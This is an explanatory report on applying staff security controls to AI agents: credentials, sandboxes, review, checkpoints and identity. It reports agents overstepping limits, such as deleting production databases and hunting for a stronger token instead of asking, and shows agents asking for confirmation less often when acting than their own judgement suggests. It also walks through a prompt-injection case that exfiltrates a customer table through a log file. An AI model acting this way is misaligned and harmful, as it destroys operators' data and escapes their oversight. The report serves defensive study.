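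Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low completion rates for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counted as failing to finish in the experiment, but an operator responsible for a production database might prefer it.

The researchers also tested labels giving each tool's response time, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. These labels did not reduce early use much for any model, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 they increased it from 18.6% to 30.7%. The privilege information in the labels therefore seems to matter. On the two Qwen models small enough to run on the researchers' laptop, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the privilege values in the labels were random. But a model can also follow a wrong label, so anyone who can edit the tool descriptions may be able to steer the agent.

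### Why an instruction is not a permission

With both the labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 never used a powerful tool too early, but it still used one at some point in 2.4% of scenarios. At 1,000 such tasks a day, that would be about 24 of them. Better instructions might reduce the number further, but they can't guarantee zero. A login without permission to delete data blocks every deletion the agent attempts with it, regardless of what the agent has read or how it reasons.

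*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's model to an untrusted user and the software that runs its tools to the kernel, the core of the operating system that decides whether a program may open a file. Security advice in the agent's instructions only influences what the model writes next, and later text can override it.

The check also has to run where the agent can't tamper with it. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents, which run on a user's own machine and can install new skills. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-processing code could interfere with the file access controls. A check at the database or the cloud provider is safer because the agent can't rewrite it.

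Instructions are still useful for choices that permissions can't settle, such as which old records to delete when deletion is part of the agent's job.

### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Many coding agents ask the user before running a command. The user can usually allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. This lets a person review each risky action, but the prompts soon pile up, as push notifications did for the Uber contractor. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

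The 93% figure doesn't show that users were careless. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The share of harmful commands that users approve would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from the 93%. The prompt can also fail when the user is attentive, as it might have when Claude Opus 5 ran a comparison command that emptied the database.

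A sandbox is a closed-off area of the computer where an agent can work freely. It reduces the need for approval prompts by limiting what the agent can affect. File limits stop the agent from changing anything outside its project, and network limits stop it from sending data elsewhere or giving commands to other systems. A sandbox needs both, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can edit system files might be able to reopen the network. OpenAI's Codex, for example, runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace.

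Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. At that rate, a programmer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight, few enough to read properly. The figure measures convenience, and Anthropic did not say how many accidents the sandbox had prevented.

A sandbox on a laptop also can't protect a remote system that the agent is supposed to use. Grigorev's agent had to reach AWS to build his website, so a sandbox would have had to let its AWS commands through. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment on Railway, so a sandbox's network limits would probably have allowed Railway's API too.

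With automatic approval, software decides instead of the user. Simple rules can let an agent run tests without asking but require a person's approval for any deletion. Another language model can judge commands that don't fit a rule. This model doesn't tire as a human reviewer would, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can subvert it too. Automatic approval is therefore better suited to actions that someone can undo.

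### Reviewing code that agents write

An agent's code changes can go through the same review as a person's. But if a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has taken part, even though the records list two accounts. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it barred the developer who assigned a task from giving the required approval for the agent's pull request. This rule preserves Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. Using a second agent as the reviewer would not preserve it, at least if the same developer controls that agent.

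But the rule does not give reviewers more time. Suppose a team of five makes 10 changes a day and each change takes half an hour to review. Each person then spends an hour a day reviewing, or two hours if agents double the number of changes. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company with a "2x" target, describes this problem.

Agents' code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites research finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that other agents do much of the reviewing for the rest. The people who took part were often directing the agent instead of independently checking its work.

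*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people review changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI-written code. About 80% of the others got a formal review from someone besides the author, a rate that had barely changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI-written code was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

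This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people account for it. The lowest review rate, below 30%, was among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But their changes were already less likely to get a review in early 2024, when the rate was about 50%, so agents can't explain the whole difference. The projects are also public AI software, and companies that require approval for production changes may have very different rates.

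A formal review doesn't show that anyone understood the change, a problem Bacchelli and Bird had already found at Microsoft. When an agent writes the code, even the developer who submits it may not fully understand it, so the reviewer may have nobody to ask.

### Undo for agents

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's work, typically made by the tool before each edit to the files. If the agent breaks the program, the user picks an earlier checkpoint and the tool puts the old files back. This is the "rewind" step of Brown and Patterson's undo for operators, without the replay.

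Checkpoints can restore only what they have saved. The ones Anthropic added to Claude Code in September 2025 covered the agent's own edits to files but not the effects of commands it ran. A user could use them to undo a bad rewrite of a function, but not to restore a cloud database that a command had deleted. The most destructive actions in the accidents of 2025 and 2026 were commands of this kind.

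Each tool that acts outside the project's files needs its own way to undo its actions. A tool that adds a user can be paired with one that removes a user, and a deletion tool can perform a soft delete. Some actions cannot be truly reversed, though a later action can repair part of the damage.

| Action | Way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore a checkpoint | Nothing, if nobody has used the file since |
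| Delete a database | Undo a soft delete or restore a backup | Lost working time and recent changes |
| Pay a supplier | Ask for a refund | Fees, or the whole sum if the supplier refuses |
| Send an e-mail | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |
| Publish a password | Replace the password | Someone may already have used it |

For the last three, delaying the action works better than trying to reverse it. A mail tool could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, as Brown and Patterson's server held back its final rejections. A payment tool could prepare a transfer for a person to release. Both delays help only if someone reviews the waiting actions.

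Parkinson and colleagues list a 2026 proposal called the Irreversibility Budget, which gives an agent a daily allowance and deducts from it for each action according to the loss that would remain afterwards. A soft delete might use almost none of the allowance, while an e-mail to 5,000 customers might use all of it. When the budget runs out, the agent needs an exception to continue. The difficult part is deciding how much to deduct, because the same delete command may erase a test file or the only copy of a customer's records.

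An agent's credential should not be able to delete its own checkpoints and backups, for the same reason that an engineer's shouldn't.

### Agent identity and official guidance

If an agent uses an employee's login, nobody can easily tell from the log which of them ran a command. Industry guidance therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity and its own limited permissions. When an agent acts for someone, its credential should identify both of them, so a log entry might read "deployment agent, on behalf of Ana". The company can then revoke the agent's access without locking Ana out.

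Separate identities can also partly substitute for a second login factor. A cloud provider can tie an agent's credential to the environment where the agent runs, as Google Cloud does for some agents, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it from another machine. The agent itself can still misuse the credential within that environment.

Official advice mostly applies the existing principle of least privilege to agents. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, in draft guidance, tells organisations to give each agent in a system only the permissions it needs. China's industry ministry advises against letting agents use administrator privileges. In 2026, NIST launched a programme on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre argues that organisations can't get the full benefits of agents without understanding how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to them. These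 documents only recommend least privilege for agents, and the recommendations have no legal force of their own.

Giving every agent an identity is also harder than giving one to every employee. An agent may create a dozen helpers that exist for a few minutes each, and no administrator could register them by hand. The system has to issue their credentials automatically, cancel them when the work ends, and record whose request started the work.

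## Does a threat model made for staff fit AI agents?

An AI agent with its own name in the log and its own short list of permissions looks much like a new employee. In the threat model for staff, an authorised person can damage anything their credential covers, and this applies to agents almost unchanged. The model also relies on assumptions about behaviour, such as that people will ask when they are blocked and report their mistakes. Some of these assumptions were never very accurate for people, and most of them don't apply to agents.

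### The argument that it fits

Amazon responded to the report about Kiro by saying that a misconfigured role can cause the same fault with any developer tool, AI-powered or not, or with a manual action. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, makes a similar case about PocketOS. It compares the agent to an employee or contractor who takes a foolish shortcut, and lists four ordinary governance failures: a token with too much access, no confirmation before a deletion, backups in the same place as the live data, and no requirement for a person to approve irreversible steps.

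The commentary gets some details wrong. For example, it calls the deletion request unauthenticated, although the agent sent a valid token. But its remedies all predate AI agents, and a credential's limits apply whether a person or an agent sends the command. The earlier deletion through the same Railway call, apparently without an agent, is good evidence for the argument. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, also describes the PocketOS deletion as an access control failure.

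The fact that a person could cause a fault by hand is weak evidence of how often it would happen. Companies have long given staff far more access than they use, and most of the excess does no harm because people rarely touch systems unrelated to their work. Companies lose this protection when an agent tries whatever seems to advance its task.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers at an unnamed company who ran coding agents with approval prompts switched off, in environments that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so reviewers found the deletions authorised and harmless, and the company did not treat them as security incidents. However, the same permissions would have let the agents delete any other table. One anecdote can't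 show how common such exposure is, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that thin evidence on frequency doesn't make an exposed production system any less urgent to fix.

### The argument that it doesn't

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway after the PocketOS accident, says that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, as he thinks it did at PocketOS. He adds that agents have no real sense of how much damage an action could do. A person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, he says, but an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

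Railway had an interest in this explanation because it draws attention away from the company's own API, though Abdelwahab also concedes the API's faults. His contrast is also too generous to people. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse while trying to stop them, whereas Claude Opus 5 stopped and reported that it had emptied the database. Abdelwahab is describing tendencies and gives no figures for people or agents.

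Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent in production is "a new kind of identity", not a tool or a service account. He says it needs its own account, its own minimal permissions, a record of its normal behaviour and a real-time audit trail. Most of these remedies are already part of the staff model, so he disagrees with Amazon less than he seems to.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) raises a more technical objection. Secure systems rely on a small core that behaves the same way every time, such as the part of an operating system that stops one user from opening another's files. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and if it correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. This is a strong reason to keep language models out of access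 checks, but not really a reason to abandon the threat model made for staff, which never relied on employees' good judgement in place of file permissions.

The point about least privilege is harder to answer. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, but an agent's job is unknown until the user types it. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab and then to summarise the same issue. The first task requires write access to the comment box, while the second requires only read access. When the system works out the permissions for the second task, the agent's context still contains everything it read during the first, including text written by strangers. Erasing that text would be safer, but the agent would also lose what it had learned.

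*AI Safety* (2026) reports that agents at AI laboratories also accessed external systems without authorisation in 2026, so the threat model should cover more than honest mistakes.

### Errors slow enough to interrupt

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case in which Claude Code erased a developer's files at about 466 a second. GitLab's accident had already shown that data can be destroyed that fast. The bigger change is that agents can leave less time between commands. An engineer reads the output, thinks and types again, which gives a colleague a chance to object, whereas an agent can send its next command as soon as the model has written it.

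Approval prompts restore the pause, but people often don't use it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

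Asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of fatigue to compare a guard that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times. In the model, by the 300th routine request the person is clicking "approve" out of habit and misses a harmful action that they would have caught among five requests. Nobody has yet tested this result on people in this form.

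According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach. But a nine-second deletion finishes before anyone interrupts it, so the delay has to be in the system that receives the command, as with the 48-hour window that Railway added.

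### Knowing which system is live

Abdelwahab says that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, whereas an agent often doesn't, or misunderstands the difference. But knowing the difference doesn't ensure that an operator, human or not, knows where the next command will run. GitLab's engineer knew the difference between his two servers and still typed the command on the wrong one.

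Wrong targets account for only a small share of the problems in everyday coding with agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and put 2.87% of the problems in a category that includes wrong paths, malformed commands and tests run against the wrong target. The agent corrected about a fifth of these itself, often because an error message exposed the fault immediately. Deleting the wrong database produces no such message, because the command succeeds.

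Agents went beyond the request in 10.20% of the problems, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it, and worked in the wrong place less often. Most of these sessions probably didn't involve a production system, so the percentages can't show what happens when an agent has an operator's credentials. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) explains that vague instructions are more dangerous in production because one command with the wrong scope can drop a database or lock an account, with no clean way to undo it.

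The safest access limits work regardless of what the agent believes about its surroundings. The agent in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) had the same access as a developer in the development environment but very little in production. There, it could write database queries, but a person had to run them through a read-only proxy. It could inspect the production servers but not restart them or change how many were running. It could have done little damage even if it had mistaken production for a test system.

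The study found that restricting the agent's access held it back more than poor reasoning did, because the faults appeared only under the live system's load and data. Someone also had to switch the server tool between environments by hand and could choose the wrong one, as Cloudflare's engineers did in March 2025.

### Asking when blocked

An employee who lacks the right permission normally asks for it, though some people borrow a colleague's password instead. Asking makes a denial useful because it brings a second person into the decision.

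PocketOS's agent looked for a stronger token and conceded that it hadn't asked first, according to Jacobs's summary of its explanation in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Such agents are designed to look for ways around obstacles. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that users often want this, for instance when the agent can finish the task without the sensitive file it asked for. But a refusal can mean "not with that file" or "don't do this at all", and the agent may mistake the second for the first.

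The best measurement of such overstepping comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tested four models on 286 tasks, each with its own statement of what the agent may do. Each model attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs a model's commands). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce overstepping, but asking the user before finishing did. Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious text did. The tasks were based on real cases of agents going too far, so the rate applies to difficult situations and would presumably be lower in ordinary work.

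Agents also ask users for confirmation less often than their own judgement suggests they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. That request reasonably covers moving a thumbnail to the trash, but it may not cover erasing it permanently. Ten models first judged proposed actions and then carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

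A company that tests an agent by asking what it would do may get a falsely reassuring answer. Comparing what the agent says it would do with what it does doesn't require a judgment about the right response. This matters because the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios often disagreed.

Clear rules helped a great deal in the same study. When a written policy settled the answer, the three models Pochampally tested were right 97.3% to 100% of the time. But PocketOS's agent had written rules too, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) adds that users rarely list everything that is off-limits. Telling an agent to stop and ask probably helps, but removing old tokens from the machine works even when the agent doesn't ask.

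### Discipline and reputation

An engineer who wipes a database has to face colleagues afterward and may be fired, whereas a model has no job to lose and usually remembers nothing in its next session unless someone has saved notes for it.

DelegationBench roughly tests whether an audience affects how often models act without asking, using 12 pairs of scenarios intended to differ only in whether other people would see the result. This difference changed the rate by between −16.7 and +1.7 percentage points, which Pochampally describes as almost nothing. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 16.7 to 63.3 points, and removing the action from the user's request lowered it by at least 78.3 points for every model. As with the audience, direct harm made little difference to how often agents overstepped in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*.

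Neither study compared the agents with employees, and having an audience is different from having a boss who can fire someone. The 12 pairs also came from only three kinds of situation. But nothing in the results suggests that agents take extra care when a mistake would be embarrassing.

Losing discipline as a deterrent may matter less for honest mistakes than it seems. Cloudflare favored quick reporting over reprimands after the 2022 phishing attack, and by 1985 Gray had stopped expecting people to make fewer mistakes. Discipline does more to prevent habitual carelessness, such as leaving production tokens in shared files or approving changes unread. For agents, the obvious replacement is to hold the person who assigned the work responsible for the agent's permissions. A company can also withdraw a permission from all its agents at once, which is easier than changing the habits of a whole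 department.

### A second factor as proof that a person is present

A second login factor proves that someone had a particular device at the moment of login. Companies then assume that the same person is behind everything the session does afterwards. That assumption was reasonable when stolen sessions were the main exception, but it is false when a user logs in and deliberately hands the session to an agent.

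Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. A user asked the agent to look into an issue on GitHub, and hidden content in the issue sent it to the attacker's page. That page contained instructions to open the settings on another website, where the user was already logged in, copy personal details and paste them into a box on the attacker's page. Requiring a hardware key to log in to that website would not have stopped the attack, because the agent acted after the user had logged in.

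NIST has asked what should replace the old assumption. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked "What constitutes a strong authentication for an AI agent?" and how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions. They planned to build on existing standards, including OAuth. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

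A second factor can still show that a person is present if the system asks for it just before a dangerous action and the agent can't supply it. An agent can't use a hardware key that needs a person's touch, but it can use a six-digit code that arrives in an inbox it can read or comes from a password manager on the same laptop. A touch shows only that someone was present, since they may have touched the key as thoughtlessly as the Uber contractor accepted a login.

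### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

A reviewer helps most when they and the author miss different things. Suppose a team makes 20 harmful changes, and a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful changes they can recognise. If the author and reviewer share a blind spot that covers half of the 20, the reviewer would miss those ten and catch about seven of the rest.

| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer with the shared blind spot |
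|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes the reviewer could recognise | 20 | 10 |
| Caught (70% of those) | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful changes let through | 6 | 13 |

Adding more reviewers makes the difference larger. A second independent reviewer would cut the 6 to about 2, whereas any number of reviewers with the same blind spot would still let at least 10 through. In practice the overlap may be more than half, because authors fix the errors they recognise before asking for a review, and the errors that remain come disproportionately from their blind spots.

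Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

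Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

These studies used exam questions and forecasts, and the evidence from code is more mixed. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models rewrote old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved the same way. The behavior changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 31.7% of those rewrites. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. How often a model made such errors didn't predict whether it would notice them.

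Using a different model as the reviewer helps in some combinations. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by a strong model from another company caught 56.7%. However, this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small and has a single author, who discloses problems in some of the records.

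*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the order mattered. Each reviewer saw a draft solution to one of 116 programming problems and wrote the final version without running it.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three others. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so self-review can be useful even when the writer and reviewer share a blind spot. But GPT-5.5 also damaged Claude's drafts, which it could not have done if it had only been able to approve or reject them.

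Attachment to its own work doesn't seem to be why a model misses its own mistakes. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four models corrections that a program had verified. The models rejected corrections to their own drafts about as often as fresh copies that didn't know who had written the drafts. Models accept a correction once something else has found the error, which favours using tests and fixed rules for the first review and a person who knows the system for changes that could do serious harm. People share blind spots too, especially if they trained together, but probably fewer than two copies of one model do.

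### Reading a document as an instruction

An engineer who finds the words "export the customer list to this address" in a log file doesn't export the customer list. A threat model made for staff assumes this without stating it. An AI agent, however, may carry out the instruction. For example, a company could ask an agent to find out why its online shop is slow, and let it read the logs and use the production database. The agent could then read the instruction in a log and export the list.

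1. A visitor types an instruction into the shop's search box, telling any agent that reads it to send the customer table to a certain web address.
2. The search fails, and the shop records the visitor's words in its log, as it does for every failed search.
3. The agent opens the log. The model now has the company's request and the visitor's words in one continuous text.
4. If the model treats the visitor's words as part of its task, it copies the table and sends it, using the company's credential.

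The visitor had no right to read the table, but the agent did and used that right on the visitor's behalf. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this deputy is worse than the old kind. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate place for data. It predicts the next piece of text from everything it has read so far, so he calls it "inherently confusable" and thinks that nobody may ever fully prevent the attack. Tymshare's repair, which let the compiler choose whose authority to use,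 has the same problem, because a model can't reliably identify which sentence led it to issue a command.

Training agents to ignore everything they read isn't an option either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns how to use a tool from its documentation, which is also outside text. An agent summarising one issue may also be right to read another issue that the first mentions. Whether such a change of plan is harmless depends on who wrote the text and how far it moves the agent from its task, and current agents often can't tell who wrote what.

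Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend asking what authority a stranger's text could cause the agent to use. David C repeats a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the example, the agent would have only an anonymous visitor's privileges as soon as it opened the log, so the attack would fail.

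But the agent could then no longer repair the shop, and operators routinely read logs, tickets and error reports that contain other people's words. The company could split the job. One agent reads the logs and can only choose a diagnosis from a fixed list, and a separate program with no access to the logs makes the corresponding change. This is safer but less useful, because the agent can't propose a repair that nobody thought of in advance. David C advises that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

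Text can also mislead people, as the phishing at Twilio showed. Although a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next, a text that misleads one agent has a good chance of misleading every other agent that runs the same model.

### What carries over for each practice

The table applies these results to the five practices. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and none comes from a trial that compared staff with agents under the same controls.

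| Practice | Carries over unchanged | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The system rejects anything outside the credential's scope, whoever sends the command | Permissions should fit the task instead of the job, and no other tokens should be within the agent's reach | Trusting the holder to leave surplus permissions unused |
| Second login factor | It protects the logins of people, including those who approve agents' work | The system should ask again just before a dangerous action, on a device that the agent can't operate | Treating a login as proof that a person is behind each later action |
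| Code review | Nobody releases a change alone, and automated tests run first | The reviewer should have different blind spots from the author and see what a command will do as well as its text | Counting a second copy of the author's model as an independent reviewer |
| Separation of production from test | Separate accounts, networks and passwords | Agents can have wide access in development, but in production only reading, with a person or a fixed program making changes | Relying on names, labels or instructions to keep the agent out of production |
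| Tested restores | Backups under a separate credential, with regular trial restores | Every route to deletion, including the API, needs a delay long enough for a person to notice | Expecting the operator to stop after an error and give a correct account of what is recoverable |
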